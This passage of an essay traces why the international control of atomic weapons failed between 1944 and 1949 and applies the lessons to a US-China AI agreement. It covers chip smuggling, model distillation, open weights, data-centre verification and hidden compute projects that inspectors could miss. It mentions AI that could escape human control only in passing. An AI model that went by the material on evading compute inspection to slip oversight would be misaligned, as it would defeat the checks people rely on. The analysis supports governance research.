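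The concessions also differed in how easily a government could undo them. The United States had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946, and after destroying them it would still have known how to build more. The Soviet Union could not have taken back a map of its mines once it had shared it. However, American officials could have checked the results of a survey, while nobody had a way to check that the Soviet Union was keeping a ban.

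Most of the public argument was about the veto, which several American critics thought was irrelevant. Wallace argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they chose, including by war, whatever the Security Council's rules were. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made similar objections. But the veto mattered in practice to the Soviet government, which believed that the United States had an unfair advantage in the Council. Without a veto, a majority friendly to Washington could have authorised an attack on the Soviet Union in the name of the United Nations. Baruch had praised the idea of removing the veto so highly to the American public that he left himself little room to drop it.

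### The talks of 1946

On 1 July, twelve days after Gromyko spoke, the United States dropped an atomic bomb on a fleet of empty warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It exploded another under water on 25 July. Truman had already postponed the tests once, and the Americans invited observers from the other countries on the Commission, including the Soviet Union. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, took the tests as evidence that the United States wanted to perfect the bomb rather than abolish it. The tests arose more from rivalry between the American armed services, since the navy wanted to show that ships still had a place in atomic war.

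Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, on 1 August. It put the American programme under a civilian commission, as most of the atomic scientists had wanted, after months of argument with supporters of military control. It also barred officials from sharing information on the industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress decided that effective international safeguards existed. Even Britain, which had sent scientists to work on the bomb, lost access. Congress provided that a later international agreement would override the law, so it did not formally contradict Baruch's offer. But it prevented the United States from sharing industrial knowledge early as a sign of good faith.

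The campaign for the act also distracted the scientists from the negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Barton Bernstein's judgement that in 1946 the scientists put far more effort into civilian control at home than into examining American plans for international control. Most Republicans and conservatives sided with the military in both debates, which probably made international control a more partisan issue.

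In New York, the Commission gave the technical questions to a committee of scientists. The committee reported in October, according to Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the US Congress. The scientists, including the Soviet one, found no technical reason to think effective control impossible, though they worked mainly from published information. Their agreement did little to help the diplomats, who disagreed about who should disarm or open up first.

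The American government was losing patience by then. Truman dismissed Wallace in September for criticising his policy towards the Soviet Union. When Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, arrived in New York in October, his friendly first remarks led American officials to expect a mild speech. In the speech, he attacked both the plan and Baruch personally, and proposed general disarmament instead. Baruch had wanted to include general disarmament in his plan, and leaving it out had made it easy for the Soviets to offer it as an alternative.

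Baruch pressed for a vote before the end of the year, when some of the Commission's members were due to leave. On 30 December ten countries voted for a report that followed the main lines of his plan: Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, China, Egypt, France, Mexico, the Netherlands and the United States. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Everyone understood the abstentions as a veto, because a scheme to control atomic energy was useless without the Soviet Union, the country most likely to build the next bomb.

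### Secrecy, public opinion and mixed motives

The officials who made these decisions often lacked basic facts. In January 1946 American military planners drew up a war plan that called for 196 atomic bombs, although the country had only a handful. Even Truman did not know the number, and he was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy gave great power to Groves, who controlled access to information. He could defeat critics by pointing out that they had not seen the evidence, and he convinced Truman that the monopoly would last a long time. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard expected a much shorter one, but security rules kept them from making their case.

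Public opinion helped commit Truman to international control in 1945 but later made compromise harder. In February 1946 newspapers reported that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets in Canada and the United States. Groves, the FBI or the Justice Department may have leaked the story. Support for sharing anything with Moscow fell, and Truman backed away from civilian control for a time. Many people believed that the Soviet Union needed only a single "atomic secret" to build the bomb. Scientists explained repeatedly, with little success, that the basic physics was public and the hard part was industrial.

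The scientists had more influence over the content of proposals than over what politicians did with them. The most detailed plan of the period could not have existed without Oppenheimer, but Truman disliked him after their first private meeting, called him a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him away from policy. The diplomat George Kennan found the campaigning scientists "as innocent as six-year-old maidens" in politics. They had no answer ready when the spy story broke or when Truman appointed Baruch. Summerscales reports that Oppenheimer later criticised the United States for working through United Nations bodies without diplomatic power instead of approaching the Soviet leaders directly, as Stimson had advised in September 1945.

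Support for control was also weaker than the number of supporters suggested. Byrnes set up the Acheson committee partly to stop Congress from taking over atomic policy. Some officials wanted to be seen to negotiate, and expected the Soviets to take the blame when the talks failed. Baruch and his team thought their plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and they preferred no agreement to a less favourable one. On Zaidi and Dafoe's reading, the administration had given up hope by mid-1946 and went on negotiating for propaganda, while Soviet diplomats wanted propaganda too, and information about the American programme. The evidence for the Soviet side is thinner, because historians have had much less access to Soviet records.

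## Whether the nuclear window was ever open, and what came later

A better American offer could have led to a treaty only if Stalin would have accepted one. Soviet documents released since the 1990s show what he was doing while the diplomats talked, but less about what he would have agreed to.

### What Stalin wanted

Soviet work on atomic energy began before any of the supposed windows. In September 1942 the State Committee of Defence's *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume research on fission and report by April 1943 whether a uranium bomb was possible. The effort stayed small during the war. When Truman hinted at the new weapon at Potsdam in July 1945, Stalin seemed uninterested. According to the Nuclear Museum, he then told his advisers that the Americans wanted "to raise the price" and that the Soviet scientists had to hurry.

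Two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) put Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, in charge of building an atomic bomb. Its decree of 20 August covered work ranging from laboratories to uranium mines in Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, and barred other officials from asking about it. The committee also told Beria to organise more spying on foreign uranium industries and atomic bombs.

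Soviet work on the bomb continued throughout the diplomacy of 1946. On 25 January, the day after the United Nations created its Atomic Energy Commission, Stalin met Igor Kurchatov, the project's chief scientist. In *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov and Stalin*, Kurchatov (1946) recorded that Stalin told him to avoid cheap methods and work quickly "in the crude basic manner". Stalin promised whatever resources the project needed, and country houses and cars for the scientists. In April the USSR Council of Ministers' *Issues of Laboratory No.2* (1946) set up a Soviet counterpart to Los Alamos. On 21 June, two days after Gromyko proposed a ban on atomic weapons, the USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) set out plans for Soviet versions of both types of American bomb.

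These orders prove that Stalin wanted a bomb, but not that he would have refused every treaty. A government that doubted it would get an agreement had good reason to start building anyway, and the United States also kept making bombs during the talks. Stalin's cables to Molotov in the autumn of 1946 reveal more about his position on a treaty. The historian David Holloway discusses them in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October a physicist advising the Soviet delegation complained that his side appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 9 November Stalin approved a call for permanent international control of atomic energy, with special inspection bodies under the Security Council.

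Holloway cautions that this apparently large concession doesn't show that Stalin thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin also wanted to keep the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, and for that he needed a respectable alternative to Baruch's plan. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Gromyko was not a neutral witness, and his remark leaves open what Stalin would have done if he had trusted an American promise to disarm.

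Hiroshima also seems to have frightened Stalin less than it frightened many Americans. Radchenko argues in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?* that Stalin wanted the bomb mainly as a mark of great-power status. In a September 1945 report, the Soviet ambassador in Tokyo played down the damage, noting that the tram tracks had survived. In November Stalin told the Polish communist leader Władysław Gomułka that armies, not atomic bombs, decided wars. If he meant it, even a warning shot as strong as Hiroshima failed to convince one of the two governments whose agreement was needed.

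### Before Hiroshima

The best case for an agreement in 1944 or early 1945 rests on the wartime alliance. The three governments were fighting the same enemy, none of them had a bomb to give up, and the Soviet programme was still small. Stalin already knew about the Manhattan Project from his spies, so telling him officially would have revealed little. He also still valued cooperation with Washington. Radchenko describes how Stalin called off a landing on the Japanese island of Hokkaido in August 1945, two days before it was due, because it would have gone beyond what he had agreed with Roosevelt at Yalta.

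However, Bohr had no terms to offer, and nobody had a detailed scheme for checking an agreement until 1946. The historian Michael Gordin notes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the United States had no agents in the Soviet Union, so it could not have checked a Soviet promise that way either. Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would still have wanted his own bomb even if Roosevelt had taken Bohr's advice. An early approach might have made the later talks less bitter, but without verification it could not have produced an enforceable agreement, whatever Stalin wanted.

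### The autumn of 1945

Optimists most regret that Truman did not take up Stimson's September 1945 proposal to approach Moscow directly. *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020) argues that this approach might well have led to an agreement that limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Stimson's proposed freeze on making bombs was more even-handed than either 1946 plan. The Soviet Union had not yet built its large atomic plants, so Stalin would have been giving up a bomb project rather than existing weapons. News of Soviet spying had not yet turned the American public against cooperation.

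But Stalin had ordered his crash programme three weeks before Stimson wrote, and Washington had no way to tell whether he had stopped it. The bomb was also already straining diplomacy. At the London foreign ministers' meeting that September, Byrnes told Molotov, apparently as a joke, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the Soviets kept stalling. Stalin instructed Molotov to show "complete adamancy".

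Washington could not rely on a freeze without inspectors, but inspection would have made the Soviet Union more vulnerable to an American attack. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that American planners in the late 1940s struggled to choose targets because they didn't know where the Soviet atomic facilities were. Several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb, so secrecy gave it some protection, which inspection would have taken away. A modest deal on sharing basic science may have been possible that autumn, but nothing in the records suggests that the two governments' minimum terms for controlling the bomb overlapped.

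### The monopoly, 1946 to 1949

By mid-1946, much of what had been missing was in place, including an official American offer and a detailed scheme for control. The governments also had plenty of time to negotiate. According to Wu, the Security Council sent the problem back to the Commission in March 1947, the Commission admitted in May 1948 that it was at a stalemate, and the talks continued until November 1949.

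But agreement became harder with time. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the Commission voted on Baruch's plan. Stalin had less reason to trade away a bomb as he came closer to having one. Williams (2005) adds in *The Quick and the Dead* that Stalin would not accept a plan that might lock in the American advantage, even briefly.

American officials had their own reasons to prefer no agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that the army had shrunk too much after the war to defend Europe against a Soviet invasion, so many officials saw the bomb as a substitute for troops. Groves thought the United States could safely give up the bomb only when somebody could enforce a ban on war itself. Williams quotes Baruch's belief that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it".

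The nuclear monopoly gave the United States less bargaining power than Baruch supposed. The country had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and it had trouble assembling and delivering them. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. But the air force could not be sure of finding the plants, and the Red Army could have overrun much of Europe in response.

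### How long Americans expected to be alone

Officials who thought the monopoly would last many years had little reason to hurry. Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), Gordin, and Zaidi and Dafoe together record a wide range of forecasts.

| Who | When | Forecast of a rival bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant | September 1944 | Others could catch up within 4 years, by 1948 |
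| Leslie Groves | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace, 1952 to 1955 |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | Perhaps 6 years, 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years if the work was completely secret, 1960 to 1965 |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Perhaps 2 years, 1947 |
| Physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | 5 years, 1951 |
| American war planners | 1946 | Probably not before 1956 |
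| American intelligence | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| Physicist Arthur Compton | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and nine days after Stalin's decree. Eight of the ten forecasts had predicted a later date. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date, and a CIA report issued five days before the test repeated the estimate's dates.

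The error came mainly from assumptions about uranium. According to Gordin, Groves knew that the United States and its partners had secretly gained control of 97 per cent of the world's known supply. The best ore they controlled was more than half uranium, while the Soviet Union often had to use ore containing 1 or 2 per cent. But uranium turned out to be fairly common, and Stalin was willing to mine poor ore at enormous cost, partly with prison labour.

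Steury describes a clue that should have corrected the estimates. In January 1947 an informant reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and analysts could think of no other use for so much of it. The shipments implied that the Soviet Union could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium a month. But the analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys and decided that the Soviet Union didn't have enough ore for that.

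Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to expect a longer monopoly, although Bush and Conant knew nearly everything and gave one of the shortest estimates. He also notes that forecasters rarely said whether they meant a first test, a stockpile or a bomb that could reach America. People predicted five years in 1945, and many were still predicting five years in 1948.

An agreement seems less urgent to someone who expects a longer monopoly. Suppose a control scheme takes three years to come into full effect, after which the United States gives up its bombs. An official who expects a 20-year monopoly thinks signing means giving up 17 years of it, while one who expects four years thinks it means giving up only one. Some American policymakers were so confident of a long monopoly that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests.

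But a correct forecast would not necessarily have led to a treaty. When the monopoly ended, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb within five months, and members of Congress began to discuss preventive war more openly. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that overconfidence had earlier helped restrain those who wanted to attack. An accurate estimate in 1946 might have made American leaders more willing to bargain, but it might also have made them more willing to strike first.

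### The historians' verdicts

Most historians doubt that full international control was within reach, but they give different reasons. Barton Bernstein, writing in 1974, blamed both governments, since neither would take the risks that the other demanded. Larry Gerber argued in 1982 that the problem predated Baruch's changes, because the Acheson-Lilienthal Report already assumed a world order on American terms. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, doubted that Stalin would have given up the bomb, but in *Danger and Survival* (1988) he criticised American leaders for making no serious effort to find out. Holloway emphasises Stalin's determination to have a bomb.

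Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko think the bomb itself made agreement impossible. Times Higher Education's review of their 2008 book, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, describes their conclusion as a choice between national sovereignty and international government. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, they argue that half measures would have protected nobody.

That reasoning is persuasive for 1946. If every country had disarmed but one had hidden five bombs, that country would have had the world's only nuclear weapons, so inspectors would have had to find every bomb. By 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons, and five hidden ones would have changed little. Governments could then accept agreements with much weaker checks, which may be why partial agreements succeeded later.

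Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined, meaning it had enough separate causes to happen even without some of them. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945 or two superpowers of equal strength.

The window for full international control was probably never open between 1944 and 1949. Before Hiroshima, nobody knew how to verify an agreement, and afterwards neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would accept what the other needed. A smaller deal is harder to rule out, because the United States never offered Stalin the freeze that Stimson proposed.

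### Four later openings

In 1952 the United States was preparing to test the first hydrogen bomb, which would be hundreds of times more powerful than the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima. A State Department panel chaired by Oppenheimer, with Bush as a member and Bundy as secretary, suggested postponing the test and proposing that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union test a hydrogen bomb. Neither country had a working hydrogen bomb yet, and neither could rely on an untested design.

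The agreement would not have needed inspectors, because such a large explosion scatters radioactive debris around the world. American aircraft had already detected the first Soviet atomic test in this way. According to the National Security Archive, that test triggered the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the other 111. If the Soviet Union had broken the agreement, the United States could have gone ahead with its own test soon afterwards.

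Truman's advisers rejected the idea, and the test took place on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a much smaller thermonuclear device in August 1953 and a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. Bundy later called the decision to go ahead a missed chance. Andrei Sakharov, one of the Soviet bomb's designers, believed that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and carried on. Stalin died four months after the American test, so a six-month delay would have left the Soviet response to his successors, although nobody in Washington could have planned on that. Verification was feasible in 1952, unlike in 1946, but we don't know whether Moscow would have agreed.

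The 1963 test ban came too late to stop the hydrogen bomb. It prohibited explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Underground explosions could be mistaken for earthquakes, so the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year. The Soviet Union would allow no more than three, and the treaty did not cover underground tests. It spared people a great deal of radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race, and both superpowers carried out more tests after it than before.

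In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, governments tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while most countries still had none. The treaty recognised as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted international inspection of their civilian nuclear material. Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, points out that experts in the 1940s had emphatically rejected this kind of inspection as too weak. Governments later chose it because they thought imperfect control was better than none.

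The experts had a point, since Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But in 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today only nine do. The treaty probably deserves part of the credit, along with American security guarantees to allies. It is also evidence against the view that a missed window is gone for good, because the superpowers agreed on it 19 years after the American monopoly ended. But it did not require either of them to give up the bombs they had built in those years.

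The superpowers failed to agree on multiple warheads, which let a single missile attack several targets. The United States had begun flight tests in August 1968 but had not deployed any when the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, and the Soviet Union had not yet tested a comparable system. Each side could watch the other's flight tests with radar and other sensors, but once a missile was in its silo, outsiders could not count its warheads. A ban would therefore have been much easier to verify before testing was complete.

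In April 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying multiple-warhead missiles, but tied it to on-site inspections that Moscow was almost certain to refuse. The Soviet Union, which was behind, offered a ban on production and deployment that would have let it continue testing. That ban would also have been much harder to verify. The Americans deployed their first multiple-warhead missiles that June, and the SALT agreements of 1972 did not limit warheads. The Soviet Union began testing its own system in 1973, and both arsenals grew rapidly. Henry Kissinger, who had directed American policy in the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully.

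The hydrogen bomb and multiple-warhead missiles are better evidence than the Baruch Plan that windows for agreement exist. In both cases, a test ban would have been fairly easy to verify but would have lost much of its value once the tests were complete, so the deadline depended on the technology rather than on the mood of the governments.

### What carries over to AI

AI chips, like uranium, are scarce enough that a country can slow its rivals by controlling the supply. Chips may be easier to control, because few factories can make the most advanced ones, while many countries have uranium in the ground. But American officials wrongly assumed that a rival would need uranium as good as theirs. A government willing to pay much more could likewise use larger numbers of inferior chips.

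Software differs more sharply from bombs. Soviet spies stole detailed descriptions of the American design, but the Soviet Union still needed a huge industry to make the plutonium. A trained AI model is a set of files, so a thief needs chips to run it but doesn't have to repeat the training. Inspectors can watch a government dismantle a bomb, but if they watch it delete a model, they can't tell whether a copy remains. Training also leaves no radioactive debris for a distant aircraft to collect, so checking a limit on AI would require the kind of access that Stalin resisted.

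Governments owned and paid for the early atomic programmes, while private companies lead in AI. A treaty would bind those companies only through national laws, and their customers and investors could lobby against it. Zaidi and Dafoe noted in 2021 that AI was already valuable throughout the economy, whereas the commercial value of atomic energy was still uncertain in 1946. They also described AI research as more open than the bomb project, although leading companies have since become much more secretive about how they build their models.

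The value of additional nuclear weapons levels off once a country can survive an attack and retaliate, which helped make loosely verified limits tolerable. Zaidi and Dafoe saw no obvious point at which the military value of AI would level off. If they are right, a little cheating on an AI agreement could matter as much as a few hidden bombs would have in 1946, and partial measures might not work. But the fear of losing control of AI, which Kokotajlo stresses, would give a government a reason for restraint that neither Truman nor Stalin had.

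The attempt to control the bomb is also only one case, as Zaidi and Dafoe stress, and a single large shock could have changed its outcome. It shows that an early warning, a terrible demonstration and a four-year monopoly don't guarantee a treaty. We can't tell from it which obstacle mattered most, because several were present at once, or how often other governments would fail in similar circumstances. The four later openings add some evidence, but less than four independent cases would, because they mostly involved the same two governments and the same family of weapons, and some people, including Oppenheimer, Bush and Gromyko, took part in more than one of these efforts.

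## How the spread of AI capabilities closes a window

The chances to ban the hydrogen bomb and multiple-warhead missiles largely disappeared once a country had finished testing them. No single test would end the chance for an agreement on AI, but the spread of AI capabilities could end it gradually, as more governments have to agree, models and methods spread beyond their owners' control, and chips reach people who are not supposed to have them. A given capability also requires fewer chips every year. This is the greatest threat to an agreement, because inspectors may eventually be unable to detect violations.

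### More governments to persuade

Each additional party that an agreement needs is one more that can refuse to sign. If each government had an 80 per cent chance of accepting and decided independently, the chance that all would accept would be 64 per cent with two governments, 33 per cent with five, and 11 per cent with ten.

Governments influence one another's decisions, and the United States and China together could put great pressure on the rest. In Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, the two bring in other countries as observers with little say, and offer them data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. That can work while no third country could do much with AI alone. A country that could build a dangerous system without American or Chinese help could demand much more in return for joining.

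### The size of the American lead

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of AI models' capabilities. By that index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, seven on average. According to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the difference in scores between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7 per cent.

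A lead is hard to measure in months. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that companies release models weeks or months apart, so there is rarely an older American model with exactly the same score as a new Chinese one. The usual figure also measures how long ago the United States had what China has now. A negotiator would rather know how long China will take to reach today's American level, but that depends on China's future supply of chips and talent.

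Closed models have a shorter lead over open-weight models, whose trained files anybody can download. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025. Because the best open-weight models are now Chinese, China's current lag is probably closer to four months than to the seven-month average since 2023.

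### Models and methods that nobody can take back

A government can order a company to switch off a closed model, but it can't do much about an open-weight model that thousands of people have already copied. An agreement reached after that point could forbid a stronger successor but could not undo the release.

The four-month lag between closed and open-weight models leaves governments little time to react. If a dangerous capability appeared in a closed model in January and the lag held, anybody could download a model with that capability in May. Governments needed five months to adopt the Chernobyl conventions, which required much less of them. They could gain time by banning the release of weights for models above some level of capability, but China would have to agree to restrict its own companies.

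Developers can also copy a closed model without stealing its files. In distillation, they train a new model on a stronger model's answers, usually for far less than the stronger model cost to develop. China's armed forces are buying models distilled from American ones, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which is based on thousands of Chinese military procurement documents. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that accusations of intellectual property theft were adding to the tension between the two governments by July 2026.

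Copying shortens a lead, but an agreement that limits chips can still work. The AI Futures Project wants Plan A's publication rules to help dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, so that no single company dominates. The plan relies on control of the chips to keep them all from going further.

### Smuggled chips

According to Astral Codex Ten, only a few companies design AI chips, including Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few manufacture them, including TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Another country would struggle to start making AI chips, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones.

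Controlling where the chips go after they leave the factory has proved difficult. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace how restricted Nvidia chips still get there. Universities acquire some, others pass through South-East Asia, and one importer with $4.6 billion of chips was already under American scrutiny. China's Ministry of State Security has set up a working group under its chief to help companies obtain and smuggle chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026).

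*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling, that is around 750,000 chips.

A finished AI model can contain evidence of which chips its developer used. Developers begin training by filling a model with random numbers, which depend partly on the type of chip that generates them, and traces of these numbers survive in the finished model. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue recovered these traces and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. Six models that four Chinese companies had released since April 2026 matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow them to buy. The companies' earlier models matched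 an older generation. The method identifies only the chips that generated the starting numbers, though it is reasonable to suppose that the same chips did the training. It also works only on models whose weights are public, so it would not expose a secret project.

Nvidia now has software that reports where its chips are, and plans to require location checks from smaller cloud companies outside the United States. The tool covers 100,000 chips and is accurate to about 20 miles at best, and the new requirement has no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Accuracy of 20 miles is enough to show that a chip sold in Malaysia is now in Shanghai, but not to show inspectors which building it is in.

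### When a project becomes small enough to hide

Suppose that training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today, that this number falls by two-thirds every year, and that inspectors could miss a site with fewer than 1,000 chips. All three numbers are illustrative. Training would take about 11,000 chips after two years and about 1,200 after four. After about 4.2 years it would take fewer than 1,000, and inspectors could miss the site.

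At two kilowatts per chip, the original project's 100,000 chips draw 200 megawatts, as much as a fair-sized city. A project with 1,000 chips draws two megawatts, about as much as a hospital, and could easily be mistaken for an ordinary business.

A threefold fall a year is close to the best-known estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a fall of about 2.8-fold a year. The estimate's range was 5 to 14 months, or a fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year.

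| Yearly fall in chips needed | Years until under 10,000 chips | Years until under 1,000 chips | Years until under 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.9 | 7.8 | 14.9 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| 5.3-fold | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.2 |

MIRI's draft agreement would let people keep 16 H100 chips without monitoring. The table leaves out improvements in chips. If new chips also did a third more work each year, the number the project needs would fall fourfold a year instead of threefold, and would drop below 1,000 in 3.3 years.

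At the threefold rate, inspectors who could find sites a tenth as large would gain only about two years. Slowing the fall from threefold to 1.8-fold would gain 3.6 years, which is a reason to restrict some research as well as chips, though research is much harder to police.

The requirement may not fall so smoothly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the gains it could explain came from changes that help large models much more than small ones. If that continues, the final drop to a number of chips that could be hidden in one room could take much longer than the table suggests. A new, far more efficient training method could instead close the window in a year.

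### What inspectors can count

A United Nations brief (2025) lists what outsiders could check now or soon, including how much compute a developer has, roughly where it is, how the developer divides it between training and running models, and where the training data came from. Compute suits verification because it is easy to quantify and a few companies own most of it. The largest data centers are already public knowledge. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), based on Epoch AI's data, shows 76 in operation and 20 under construction, but it leaves out smaller ones.

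Finding a data centre is much easier than knowing what its chips are doing. Satellites and spies can reveal the broad shape of a rival's investments but give little reliable detail about its computations, so checking those requires the rival's cooperation. In the fullest study of this problem, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford, July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Under one of their schemes, governments would install monitoring devices in data centres and build a separate facility, checked by both sides, to analyse the results without revealing secrets.

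Plan A's forecasters are more optimistic, with Astral Codex Ten reporting that the equipment would take one to two years to prepare. The two estimates don't strictly conflict, because Harack and colleagues assessed only the present and a point five years away, and elsewhere wrote of "a few years". But one to two years is a short time to design devices that two hostile governments would both trust and install them in each other's most valuable buildings.

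Governments could sign an agreement before the equipment is ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed access. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, points out that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, whereas better tools would let the data centres run again. The missing equipment therefore makes a pause more expensive, because it is much easier to check that a data centre is shut down than to check that it is only answering customers' questions.

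None of this equipment finds data centres that a government has not declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a design for recording what enters and leaves a group of AI chips, explicitly excludes hidden chips. The draft proposal *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* also excludes them. Its author agreed with a critic that unknown data centres could defeat the scheme, and thought the solution was more political than technical.

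The Oxford report's strongest challenge to Plan A concerns small sites. Plan A depends on inspectors finding all but 1 or 2 per cent of AI chips. Harack and colleagues assumed that developers will be able to train a large model across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, in which case inspectors would have to cover small sites too. They chose this assumption to make their conclusions robust, not as a forecast. If it proves correct, a government could use the chips that inspectors missed in a single project without putting them in one place.

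### Plan A's hidden project

The forecasters accept that China would probably hide some chips. They estimate that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. According to Astral Codex Ten, they estimate that such a project would need somewhat more than ten years to build a superintelligence, which is one reason Plan A aims to finish its work by 2040.

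That seems far too long, because in the scenario the pause begins only about a year before an unrestrained race would have produced superintelligence. The hidden project is slow because it is short of chips. It has the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research. The project therefore has about 1/200 of the compute used by the research it is trying to replace. If, for example, the speed of research rose with the square root of the number of chips, the project would need 14 years to do one year's work.

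Efficiency gains could undo this result. Suppose published research cut the compute needed threefold every year and the hidden project could use all of that research. Its 500,000 chips would then do the work of 100 million after 4.8 years. For that to take at least ten years, the compute needed would have to fall by less than about 1.7-fold a year, slightly slower than the slowest rate in the table. To address this, governments in the forecasters' scenario hold back new algorithms and let AI improve mainly by adding chips, which a hidden project can't easily copy. The forecasters also think inspectors would very likely discover a project of this size within a decade.

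The smuggling figures are a reason to doubt the starting estimate. China may already have more restricted Nvidia chips than the hidden project in the scenario, and investigators would trace chips largely through sales records, which smugglers falsify. But many of these chips are probably in commercial data centres that Beijing could declare to inspectors if it signed a deal, and they would be a small part of the 200 million chips in the scenario.

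One forecaster has written that hidden projects become much more worrying if a deal begins when AI is already doing most AI research, because anyone breaking the deal would have less left to discover. On that view, every advance before the deal shortens the time inspectors have to catch a violation, even if the number of hidden chips stays the same.

### Why the window might stay open

The most capable AI may remain expensive even as older AI becomes cheap. The models at the front of Epoch AI's index are still all American, and The Next Web reports that American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, 23 times China's $12.4 billion. The smuggling is further evidence, since Chinese companies and their government would not go to so much trouble for Nvidia chips if domestic ones were good enough. An agreement that covered a few companies and factories might therefore control the frontier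 for many years.

How reassuring the high cost of frontier AI is depends on the danger. If the main fear is that one country will dominate another, an old capability matters less as others move ahead. But a system that could escape human control or help someone start a pandemic would remain dangerous however far ahead the leaders were, so the high cost would only delay the problem.

The spread of AI capabilities can also give governments a new reason to agree. A country that feels safe while only its own companies have a dangerous capability may feel less safe once criminals and smaller rivals have it too. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because neither wanted dozens of nuclear-armed states. The United States and China might find it easier to agree on keeping dangerous models away from everyone else than on limiting each other.

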